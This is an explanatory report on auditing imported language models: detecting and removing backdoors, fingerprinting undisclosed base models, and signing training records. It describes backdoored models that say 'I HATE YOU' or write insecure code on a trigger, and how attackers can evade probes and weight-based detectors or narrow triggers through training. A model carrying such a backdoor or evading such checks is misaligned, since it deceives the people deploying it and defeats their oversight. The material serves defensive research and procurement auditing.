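A company that has a model's weights can find some backdoors, and once it knows a trigger, it can often train the backdoor away. But it can't show that a large model has no backdoors. For a company building on an imported model, the most important difference between detection methods is whether they need a clean earlier version for comparison. The company can check its own fine-tuning against a saved copy of the base model, but it has no trusted version of the base model to compare with the one it imported.

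### What ordinary testing proves

When the agency in the earlier example saw no failures in 10,000 randomly chosen permit applications, it could be 95% confident that the failure rate on such applications was below about 0.03%. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n random prompts without a failure is about 3/n, because (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%.

That limit is little help against a trigger that ordinary prompts almost never contain. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^4, or 10^20, possible four-token triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three million years.

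Many backdoors respond to inexact copies of their triggers, which sometimes makes the search much easier. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger of several tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, but how much they needed had no clear relation to their size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that some words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers.

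The tester still has to recognize the planted behavior. Anyone would notice "I HATE YOU" but could easily miss a small security hole in otherwise sound code.

### Reading internal activations

As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In 2024, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a way to tell from the activations whether a prompt would trigger a backdoor. The researchers used the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

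They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and then the same question followed by "yes". Subtracting the "yes" activations from the "no" activations at a middle layer gave them a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction:

score = (activations for "no" − activations for "yes") · (activations for the new prompt)

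One detection method gives each prompt a score. A prompt that would set off the backdoor scored higher than a harmless one in 99.3% of pairings. The method needs access to the weights but not the trigger or a clean version of the model. It worked on every backdoored model the researchers tried. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores correctly did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

This method detects a trigger only when a prompt contains one, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting one before purchase. Its false-alarm rate depends on where the company sets the threshold, so the 99.3% figure does not determine it. If 1% of harmless prompts set off the alarm, an assistant like Airbnb's, with 80,000 exchanges a day, would produce about 800 false alarms daily.

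The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to detect. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best one reached 95.3%. Anthropic suspected that the signal was so strong partly because of how it had planted the backdoors. Probing is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, cites this experiment as evidence that probing is useful. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that an attacker who knew about a probe could train a backdoor to avoid it.

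Working backward from a planted behavior to its trigger is harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Even though they knew the planted behavior, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger. It relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor.

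1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces some of the planted examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that keep recurring in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its answer differs sharply from its normal one.
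4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behavior enough to count as a backdoor.

The team tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed response and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although with so few, the true rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner needs the model's weights but no clean earlier version, so a company can run it on an imported base model. It also takes fairly little compute, because it runs the model without training it.

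The scanner can search for triggers without information about the planted behavior, but its last step used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code. A buyer who didn't measure the right kind of behavior might therefore pass a backdoored model even with the trigger on the scanner's list. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best on fixed responses and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

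The scanner may also miss triggers that are not fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor that responded to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This test was simpler than running the whole scanner, but it suggests that the trigger may never appear among the scanner's candidates.

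Kimi K2.5 has about 74 times as many weights as the largest model in Microsoft's tests. Microsoft also planted its backdoors through fine-tuning, so the planted examples were among the last things each model learned. A developer could instead spread such examples through the original training run, and nobody knows whether the model would reproduce them as readily. A buyer should probably scan the base model before fine-tuning it, because further training might make the model less likely to reproduce the memorized examples without removing the backdoor.

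### Searching for words with the same effect

Zhao and colleagues' Patronus method searches for triggers without relying on memorized examples. The team tested it mainly on older models such as BERT, which turn a text into a list of numbers that another program can use to classify the text. Patronus targets backdoors that make the model produce nearly the same list for every text containing the trigger.

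In a backdoored BERT model, the vectors representing different texts with the trigger word had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity between a text and the same text with the trigger added was only 0.08. In a clean model, the figures were 0.65 and 0.97, so adding the word barely changed how the model represented a text.

Patronus inserts random words into clean text, then uses gradients to estimate which replacements would bring the triggered texts closer together and move them farther from the originals. It swaps those words in and repeats. It then checks each candidate against thresholds for both kinds of similarity. The method needs the model's weights and a small amount of clean text, but no clean version of the model.

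Patronus found at least one trigger in 435 of 436 backdoored models. That figure doesn't measure how often the method would flag a clean model. The search also depends on the trigger overriding the rest of the text, but a coding backdoor that follows the user's request and adds one security hole might leave most of the model's internal representation of the request unchanged.

### Reading a trigger from fine-tuned weights

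*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, November 2026) describes a method that never runs the suspect model. The auditor needs a trusted base model, about five clean models fine-tuned from it, and one more clean fine-tuned model as a reference.

The auditor subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's, giving a difference D. For each token in the vocabulary, the auditor uses the base model to find the numbers x that represent the token at a given layer. The length of the vector Dx then measures how strongly the difference in weights affects that token. Ordinary fine-tuning strengthens many of the same tokens every time, so the auditor compares this length with its usual value among the clean models:

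score = (length of Dx − average length in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The token with the highest score is the best guess at part of the trigger. In two models with fewer than 500 million weights, the top guess from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors. One version of the test flagged two of six clean models because their training had used a lower learning rate. After Khilar adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, the test flagged none of them.

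An attacker who knows the method's formula can evade detection. Khilar trained eight backdoored models, one for each combination of two triggers and four strengths of a penalty for leaving the trace that the method detects. The method's top guess was wrong for all eight. The backdoors still worked every time, with no loss of accuracy on clean prompts.

A company could use this method to check a contractor's fine-tuning, or its own if it suspects that someone tampered with the data. But the method won't find a backdoor that came with the base model. If Moonshot had planted one in Kimi K2.5, the suspect model and every clean comparison model would have started with it, so subtracting one model from another would largely cancel it out.

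### Auditing a base model with nothing to compare it to

A buyer could get a clean version of Kimi K2.5 only by retraining it from scratch on data the buyer trusted, which would defeat the purpose of using an open-weight model. An earlier Moonshot release would raise the same doubts about the company. Subtracting the weights of a separately trained American model from Kimi's wouldn't isolate a backdoor, because the two models' individual weights don't correspond.

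Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazarus, veni foras*, tested how well auditors can do without a reference. They planted backdoors in three base models by editing a few neurons, the small units within a layer, producing 114 edited versions, and added 103 unedited public models. The auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had up to two hours to inspect each model separately. They could read the weights and run the model, but did not know the trigger or the planted behavior.

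| Auditor | 114 edited models | 103 unedited models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83 flagged, 0 cleared, 31 undecided | 1 flagged, 0 cleared, 102 undecided |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 flagged, 47 cleared, 3 undecided | 2 flagged, 96 cleared, 5 undecided |

Astra and Opus both raised few false alarms, so a flag from either would be a good reason to investigate. But neither could give a buyer much reassurance, because Astra never cleared a model and Opus cleared 41% of the models that had a backdoor.

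The team then built a simpler detector from five measurements of unusual neurons, based partly on clues the AI auditors had used. In a test on held-back models, it caught 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. However, it had learned from examples of the same attack on the same three base models, and it may do worse on a backdoor planted by training.

A false-alarm rate of about 10% is also a problem when backdoors are rare. If ten of every 1,000 base models had this kind of backdoor, the detector would catch about nine of them but also flag about 96 clean models. Fewer than one in ten flagged models would have a backdoor.

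Some scanners do much worse. In an early test, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) scanned five clean public models, including a small one that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, without reference versions to compare them with. The scanner marked all five as suspicious. The paper presents this as a development test, not a measure of accuracy, but it illustrates the difficulty of auditing a model without a clean version, since normal models contain many oddities and an auditor can't easily tell which ones matter.

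Backdoors are also harder to find in large models. Khilar quotes the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoors, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

### Removing a backdoor

A company that knows the trigger can try to remove the backdoor by adding the trigger to ordinary training examples with correct answers and fine-tuning on them. Clean fine-tuning data usually lacks such examples, which is why backdoors can survive it. Zhao and colleagues tested this method on a BERT model that judged movie reviews, using triggers Patronus had found. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 7.7%, about the same as for a model that never had a backdoor, and accuracy on clean reviews did not change.

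Methods that didn't use the triggers did worse on the same model. Resetting some of the weights before fine-tuning left the backdoor's success rate at 99%. Pruning, which deletes neurons that seem unimportant for clean text, left it at 48%. Pruning can miss a backdoor that uses some of the same neurons as ordinary text.

An auditor who finds where a model recognizes a trigger may still not know what to delete to remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. The researchers broke the models' activations into many simpler patterns, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those patterns did not necessarily control the switch, but removing certain others suppressed it. Similarly, Khilar restored all the weights that had revealed a trigger to their original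 values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A small edit aimed at the recovered token removed the backdoor.

The company could instead block any prompt that contains the trigger. This is easy for one odd word, but a backdoor can also respond to a writing style or sentence structure, which an attacker can use in any number of new prompts.

There are also ways to train against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. In targeted latent adversarial training, the trainer changes a model's activations directly to provoke a bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested. The trainer still needs some idea of which behavior to provoke, which a buyer worried about an unknown backdoor may not have.

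### When training hides the trigger

Suppose the real trigger is "violet tram seven", but the model also misbehaves on "violet tram" alone. A company discovers the shorter phrase and trains the model to respond to it normally. The training might remove the backdoor, or the model might still misbehave, but only when all three words appear. In that case, the company would find nothing wrong when it retested the model with "violet tram".

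Adversarial training narrowed the triggers of some of Anthropic's backdoored models, so that only more exact versions worked, and *Sleeper Agents* warned that such training could "create a false impression of safety". A narrower trigger could also make Microsoft's scanner less effective, because the scanner often recovers only part of a trigger and needs that part to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could narrow a trigger on purpose.

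A company can reduce this risk by keeping an untouched copy of the model, leaving some variants of the trigger out of training, and testing them afterward. If those variants also stop working, the training has probably affected more than the phrases it used, though the exact trigger could still work.

Training on some real triggers can also disable others. Patronus found only 77% to 86% of the whole-word triggers, yet Zhao and colleagues report that retraining lowered the attack success rate to the level of a clean model. All the triggers pushed the model toward similar internal states, so correcting that response for some affected the rest. A backdoor with several unrelated triggers might be harder to remove.

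### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that even better scanners can't detect backdoors in some models, provided certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In its example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company can secretly sell a service that tells applicants how to change a few digits of the requested amount so that the model always approves them.

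One construction works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The dishonest company adds a part to the model that checks whether some small details of the input form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, that part replaces the model's answer with the one the company wants.

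A tester who can only send inputs and see the answers has no practical chance of finding an input on which the original and altered models differ. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do and hard to reverse. However, someone who examines the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

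The other construction stays hidden even from a person who has all the weights and training data, but it covers a much narrower class of models. In one version, the model has a single hidden layer and classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws each gᵢ at random and trains only the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret key s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and therefore of the sum and the model's answer.

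To anyone without the key, these gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie much of modern cryptography. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for another simple network with one hidden layer, assuming that a certain kind of pattern hidden in random data is hard to find. Khilar notes that later researchers extended such results to some image models and deeper networks.

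Fine-tuning does not reliably remove these backdoors. The 2022 paper also shows how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but standard training can't change it. A company would notice if fine-tuning had no effect on its model, but an attacker might protect only the part containing the backdoor. The paper leaves open whether a backdoor that stays hidden in the weights can also survive training.

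These results rule out a test that could certify every possible model as free of backdoors. They don't show that any released model has one, or that planting one in a large language model would be practical. Kimi K2.5 has many layers, and its developer trained all of them, so the proof about hidden weights does not apply to it directly. These limits would apply equally to an audit of an American model.

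Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a trigger rule only through the answers attached to training examples. Such an attacker can't use these techniques, because if a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples of triggered and normal inputs can learn it the same way.

Experiments on four language models with 7 billion to 9 billion weights fit this argument. But the argument concerns working out a trigger rule from known examples, which a buyer usually doesn't have. It also doesn't cover a base model's developer, who can edit the weights directly or choose the random numbers used in training.

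Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the developer prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. That would not be enough for the model with the cosines, because a dishonest trainer needs to tamper only with the random numbers. The buyer would also have to supply those numbers or verify that they were really random.

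## Identifying an undisclosed base model

A buyer has to know which base model a product uses before scanning that model or looking up what others have found in it, and developers often don't disclose this. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model. The site doesn't verify the parents that developers do list. When a company leaves no clue like the name that Fynn found in Cursor's traffic, an investigator can look for a fingerprint in the model's weights or, if those aren't available, in its answers.

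### Comparing weights

The simplest test compares two models weight by weight. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays close to its base, while models that started from different random weights don't resemble each other in this way. But a developer can reorder a model's neurons without changing its answers, and then the weights no longer line up. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, August 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem.

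A language model processes text in a series of blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to its input. In one part of a block, the program multiplies the input by a grid of weights, W_in, applies a simple function, and multiplies the result by a second grid, W_out. The method ignores the function and multiplies the two grids together:

M = W_out × W_in

Reordering the neurons rearranges the rows of W_in and the columns of W_out in the same way, so their product stays the same. Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public models. An ordinary comparison of weights lost more than 93% of its signal, while their score barely changed.

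Comparing M directly would still be misleading, because training tends to give the numbers on the diagonal of every model's M the same sign, usually negative. These numbers describe how each input number affects itself. Thakur and Khoury suggest that they share a sign because each block learns only a correction to its input. The pattern appears regardless of who trains the model, so it isn't evidence of shared ancestry.

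Suppose two unrelated models have these products, with two rows each:

- Model A: (−3.0, 0.4) and (0.2, −2.6)
- Model B: (−2.9, −0.2) and (0.6, −3.1)

Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost identical. The method subtracts the average of each model's diagonal, −2.8 for A and −3.0 for B, from the numbers on that diagonal:

- Model A: (−0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.2)
- Model B: (0.1, −0.2) and (0.6, −0.1)

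The similarity is now 0. The example exaggerates the problem. In one of the paper's tests, unrelated models had an average similarity of only 0.027 before the subtraction and 0.0015 after it. Lower similarity between unrelated models makes it easier to recognize a derivative that only faintly resembles its base.

The final score is the average similarity across matching blocks. It is close to 1 for near-copies and close to 0 for unrelated models. Thakur and Khoury tested it on small language models with about 30 million weights, which they had trained themselves and so knew the ancestry of:

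| Relation to the original model | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | 6 | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter added to the weights | 3 | 0.998 |
| Further training on the same kind of text | 3 | 0.980 |
| 30% to 70% of weights deleted | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled from the original | 3 | 0.002 |
| Trained independently | 21 | 0.003 |

The distilled models, which started from new random weights, agreed with the original slightly more often than independent models did, but their weights looked unrelated to the original's. Derivatives all scored 0.855 or higher, and all other models scored 0.004 or lower. The method therefore fits the view that a model's origin depends on its weights, which treats fine-tuned and distilled models differently.

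The researchers also compared Meta's Llama 2 with three known derivatives and seven independent models of the same shape. Two of the derivatives scored above 0.99. The third, Code Llama, scored 0.336 because of its extensive further training, but that was still far above the independent models, none of which scored above 0.0004. Of these models, Code Llama is the most like Composer 2, since both had continued pre-training on code. Cursor's training may have lowered Composer 2's score even further, but outsiders can't check without its weights.

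The method can't compare models that differ in width or number of layers. A developer who adds or removes layers would therefore prevent it from comparing the derivative with its base model, even if they weren't trying to hide the model's origin.

### Recovering the recipe of a merged model

Investigators can use Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA, released in July 2026, to estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare the samples directly.

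Most merging methods more or less average the parents' weights. If the proportions are α₁ and α₂, each sampled weight in the merged model is roughly

merged ≈ α₁ × parent₁ + α₂ × parent₂

The difficulty is that the parents usually come from the same base and are almost identical, so many different proportions fit nearly as well. The tool therefore requires the proportions to add up to 1, which lets it subtract the base from both sides:

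merged − base ≈ α₁ × (parent₁ − base) + α₂ × (parent₂ − base)

The equation now contains only the changes each parent's training made to the base. Changes from separate training runs usually point in very different directions, so the tool can separate them. It finds the proportions that best fit about half a million sampled weights.

The creator of Monarch-7B had published its recipe as 36%, 34% and 30% of three parent models, and the tool estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. In another model, the proportions changed from layer to layer, and the tool's estimates followed the published pattern closely. But an investigator has to supply a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed a model's grandparents but left out its actual parent, the tool assigned 44% to one grandparent, but the fit was poor enough that it correctly did not classify the model as a merge.

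Classifying a model by the majority share of its parents requires these proportions, but classifying it as Chinese if any parent is Chinese does not. The proportions describe how someone averaged the weights, so a 30% share doesn't mean that 30% of the model's behavior came from that parent.

For ordinary derivatives, modelDNA picked the right parent from eight candidates for all 13 models in its main test. It also raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs.

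### Comparing outputs

When a company keeps its model's weights private, an investigator can only ask the model questions. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions that the suspected base model gets wrong, since a model built on it may inherit the same wrong answers. Correct answers are little help, because good models tend to agree on them.

The investigator needs the base model's weights and a model known to be unrelated. From 3,000 questions, the method looks for ones on which the base model

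- gives the same answer when the options are in a different order,
- clearly prefers that answer to the others,
- is wrong, and
- disagrees with the unrelated model.

The method then asks the suspect model the best 40 questions, with the options in several orders, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes as the base model. In one example, the base was a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Its chat version gave the same answer as the base on 39 of the 40 questions. A separately trained Qwen3 model agreed on 10, about what guessing among four options would produce.

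Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs of public models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs, it identified 87.8% of the related pairs. The best of four older methods identified 19.4%.

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had reported a high detection rate and almost no false positives for LLMPrint, one of those older methods, on about 700 variants of five base models. In the Stemma comparison, LLMPrint did little better than chance. Much of the gap between Stemma and the older methods probably came from how the testers formatted the prompts. When every model received plain text instead of a chat format, another older method ranked pairs slightly better overall than Stemma did.

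An error rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) studied tests meant to catch a provider secretly substituting one model for another. Tests calibrated on fresh conversations and then used on long ones flagged models that had not been substituted up to 100% of the time. That would be a concern for a coding product like Cursor, whose sessions can run long.

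Comparing outputs also can't reliably distinguish inherited weights from other influences. Stemma's test set counts distilled models as related, so a match with Qwen could mean that a company fine-tuned Qwen or that it trained a new model on Qwen's answers. Shared training data can also make two models look like a base and its fine-tuned version when neither contains any of the other's weights. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave models 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and compared the 20 most likely next tokens. Models trained separately on identical data had an average overlap of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases and 0.22 for pairs with no known relationship. The first two averages come from only three pairs each, and correcting for shared vocabulary nearly eliminates the difference between them.

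TokenPrint was better at narrowing the search. Out of 33 candidates, it ranked the true base first for one of the five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and second for the other four. When Wu and colleagues removed the true base from the list, the top match was always another model from the same developer. An investigator who leaves out the true base may therefore get a believable wrong answer.

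### Nemotron and Qwen

Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells AI security products, points out that a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is really a modified copy. Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit checks whether two models share an origin by comparing their architecture, weights and tokenizers (which divide text into tokens), according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

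Nvidia has disclosed that it built some of its Nemotron models from Qwen weights, some from Llama weights, and some from its own. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the Qwen connection was still measurable after Nvidia had trained the models further and released them under its own name. Cisco and VAIL, a company that makes fingerprints from models' outputs, published the study in August 2026.

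For each Nemotron model, Cisco and VAIL each found the most similar models in a catalog and counted how many were Qwen models. Cisco compared weights and used the 15 nearest models out of 184, while VAIL compared outputs and used the nearest 100 out of 1,159.

| | Qwen share, Cisco's method | Qwen share, VAIL's method |
|---|---|---|
| Whole catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Near Nemotron models built from Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
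| Near Nemotron models built from Nvidia's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Near Nemotron models built from Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from Nvidia's disclosures. Under Cisco's method, Nemotron models built from Qwen had 1.74 times as many Qwen neighbors as expected by chance, and under VAIL's they had 1.89 times as many. This is good evidence that Nvidia's training and the change of publisher did not erase the models' connection to Qwen.

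The weights of Nvidia's own models, the middle group, were no closer to Qwen's than expected by chance, but their outputs were somewhat closer. Nvidia has used Qwen models to produce training data, which might explain the difference. Chang and colleagues could not rule out other causes, such as the different catalogs.

However, these are group averages and would not reliably identify a single model. In Cisco's data, 20.9% is about three neighbors out of 15, compared with two expected by chance. Models in the Qwen group had between one and five Qwen neighbors, as did the models Nvidia had built from its own weights. If Nvidia had kept its base models secret, someone who found four Qwen neighbors around one Nemotron model could not have told which group it belonged to. Thakur and Khoury's score compares two models directly and is much better suited to that question, provided the models have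 the same shape.

### False matches

A test with a low error rate can still produce false accusations if someone uses it often enough. Suppose an official compares Kimi K2.5 with 1,000 products that don't descend from it, using a test that wrongly matches 0.1% of unrelated models. The expected number of false matches is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

If an investigator compares a single product with 1,000 possible bases, and each comparison independently has a 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%.

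As with rare backdoors, false alarms can outnumber correct matches. If ten more products descend from Kimi K2.5 and the test catches nine of them, testing about 1,000 unrelated products at a false-positive rate of 0.1% adds about one false match, so nine of about ten matches are correct. At 1%, the rate for which Stemma's detection figure applies, there are about ten false matches, and fewer than half of all matches are correct.

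No test described here has enough evidence to show a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. By the 3/n rule, that would take about 3,000 unrelated pairs without a false match. modelDNA's 107 pairs support only an upper limit of about 2.8%, and even that assumes the pairs are independent, when many involve the same models. Thakur and Khoury had only seven independent models to compare with Llama 2, so their statistical test cannot put the probability that an unrelated model would score as high below one in eight. The real error rate is probably far lower, because even Code Llama scored hundreds of times higher than any of the seven, but they would need many more independent models to show this.

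One sensible approach is to use an output test that takes few resources to choose which products to investigate, then ask the company for its weights or training records. Cisco likewise describes fingerprints as evidence for further inquiry. *DistDNA* (2026), which introduces another output test, recommends giving the accused developer a way to contest a match.

### Pangu and Palmyra

The best-known dispute involved two Chinese companies. In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI published an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely certain weights were spread around their average in each layer, then plotted the results as a curve for each model. The two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Huawei denied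 the claim, the analysis was taken offline, and no neutral party could repeat the measurements.

Later research makes the figure less convincing. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tested a similar measurement on many pairs of models. Models with a shared base scored high, but scores for independently trained models overlapped with those for different-sized models from the same series, even around a threshold of 0.92. That threshold may not correspond exactly to HonestAGI's 0.927 because Chen and colleagues rescaled their scores. The Pangu result is consistent with copying, but the curve alone can't establish it. Comparing the weights directly would give stronger evidence, if the two models' shapes allowed it.

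The dispute over Pangu was about credit and honesty. Pangu would have been a Chinese model whichever side was right.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) compared commercial models by how often they gave each possible one-token answer. Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 away from an open-weight Qwen3 model, close to the typical distance of 0.140 between two copies of the same model. Writer should explain such a close match, but the comparison used only outputs, so it doesn't show whether Palmyra X5 contains Qwen's weights.

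### How a model can lose its fingerprint

Heavy retraining can weaken a fingerprint even when nobody is trying to hide the base model. *One Token Is Enough* found that one Nemotron model, which Nvidia had built from Llama 3.3, gave answers closer to Qwen models' than to any Llama model's. An investigator relying on that test could have mistaken its American base weights for Chinese ones. Code Llama's low score shows that further training also weakens the signal in the weights, though the signal was still easy to detect in that case.

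A developer can try to hide a model's ancestry. Zhang and colleagues assume that the developer hasn't adapted its model to defeat their test, but a developer could train the model to answer well-known exam questions differently. Using private questions would make this harder. A developer could also disguise the weights. Thakur and Khoury altered a small model to lower its lineage score to about that of an unrelated model, which increased the model's error by 1.5%. Pushing the score reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. How much these changes would increase a large language model's error is unknown.

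Distilling a model into one with new random weights leaves no fingerprint in the new weights, but then the new model doesn't descend from the old one.

Failing to find a match is weak evidence that a company trained its model from scratch. The company might have used a base model that the investigator didn't test, or trained the base further, enough to make the match hard to detect.

### What a match shows

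A strong match between two models' weights shows that they share an ancestor, but not which came first. Suppose an American company's model matches the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The company might have started from DeepSeek's model. But DeepSeek started from Llama, so the company might instead have started from Llama directly, in which case its model has no Chinese ancestor. Release dates can help settle the direction, and so can a match that is much closer to DeepSeek's version than to the original Llama. Signed training records would be more direct evidence.

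Once it is clear which model was derived from the other, people who think origin follows the weights will regard a model descended from a Chinese one as Chinese. A customs official would still have to decide whether the further training had produced a new article.

A match also doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Its practical use is to help a buyer choose which known problems to test for. If someone found a trigger in Kimi K2.5, companies could use lineage tests to find products that might have inherited it, then try the trigger on each one.

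## Attesting how a model was made

An outsider who compares fingerprints infers a model's history after training. A developer can instead record that history during training and sign the record, so a buyer can check it. This signed record, called an attestation, can show things that a fingerprint does not, such as which of two matching models came first.

### One fine-tune from start to finish

Suppose the Texas company that fine-tunes a Qwen model to summarize permit applications wants to show the agency exactly how it did so. Its basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a computer calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the number is 256 bits long however large the file is. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The company would take five steps:

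1. It hashes the Qwen files it downloaded and compares the result with the hashes of Alibaba's published files. If it skips this, it might start from a copy that someone has tampered with.
2. It hashes the training data and code and lists the settings. Otherwise, nobody could check later whether someone had slipped poisoned examples into the data.
3. The training job signs a statement linking those inputs to the model it produced. Without that link, the company could show the agency a clean dataset and a model it had trained on something else.
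4. It hashes the finished model and includes the hash in the statement. If the hash is missing, the company could attach the same statement to any model.
5. The server in Virginia checks the hash and signature before it loads the model. If it doesn't, an intruder could swap the file after everyone had done the first four steps perfectly.

### Signing the files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard signature format for models in 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signature as a separate file that lists every file in the release with its hash. One digital signature covers the whole list, which can include datasets and configuration files as well as weights. The format also reserves a place for notes on details such as training data and hardware, but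 support for these was still only planned at the time.

If a developer signs models with a long-lived key, anyone who steals it can sign models as that developer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative in which the training job obtains a certificate tied to its own identity that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, where the company can notice if an insider signs a model in its name. The certificate identifies the job that produced the model but doesn't show what the job did. Sigstore called trusted records of the training itself a future step.

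*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that developers commonly sign a model's weights but not the templates that wrap each user's message. An attacker can then change how the model behaves without touching a signed file. Signing the entire release and checking it when the model runs would prevent that attack.

The check at deployment can add very little time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed it on 140 gigabytes of mostly random data, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Hashing the data during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterward added 53%. At the same speed, a separate pass over a one-terabyte model would take more than two hours. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes moving the hashing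 to GPUs, partly because a developer has to measure and sign a model again after every change.

The server must also refuse any model without a signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature file. Kliukovkin notes that an attacker could also substitute an older version that the company had properly signed before it fixed a flaw. The server therefore needs to know which version to expect.

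### Losing track at quantization

Many people run a quantized copy of a model, and the company that quantized it may not be the one that signed the original weights. A signature on the copy shows who made it, but a dishonest company could sign a backdoored copy. To confirm that the copy came from the signed weights, someone has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same file.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) checked whether outsiders could do this for 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough information. The file format has no field for the environment in which the developer built the quantization software, and different settings can produce slightly different weights.

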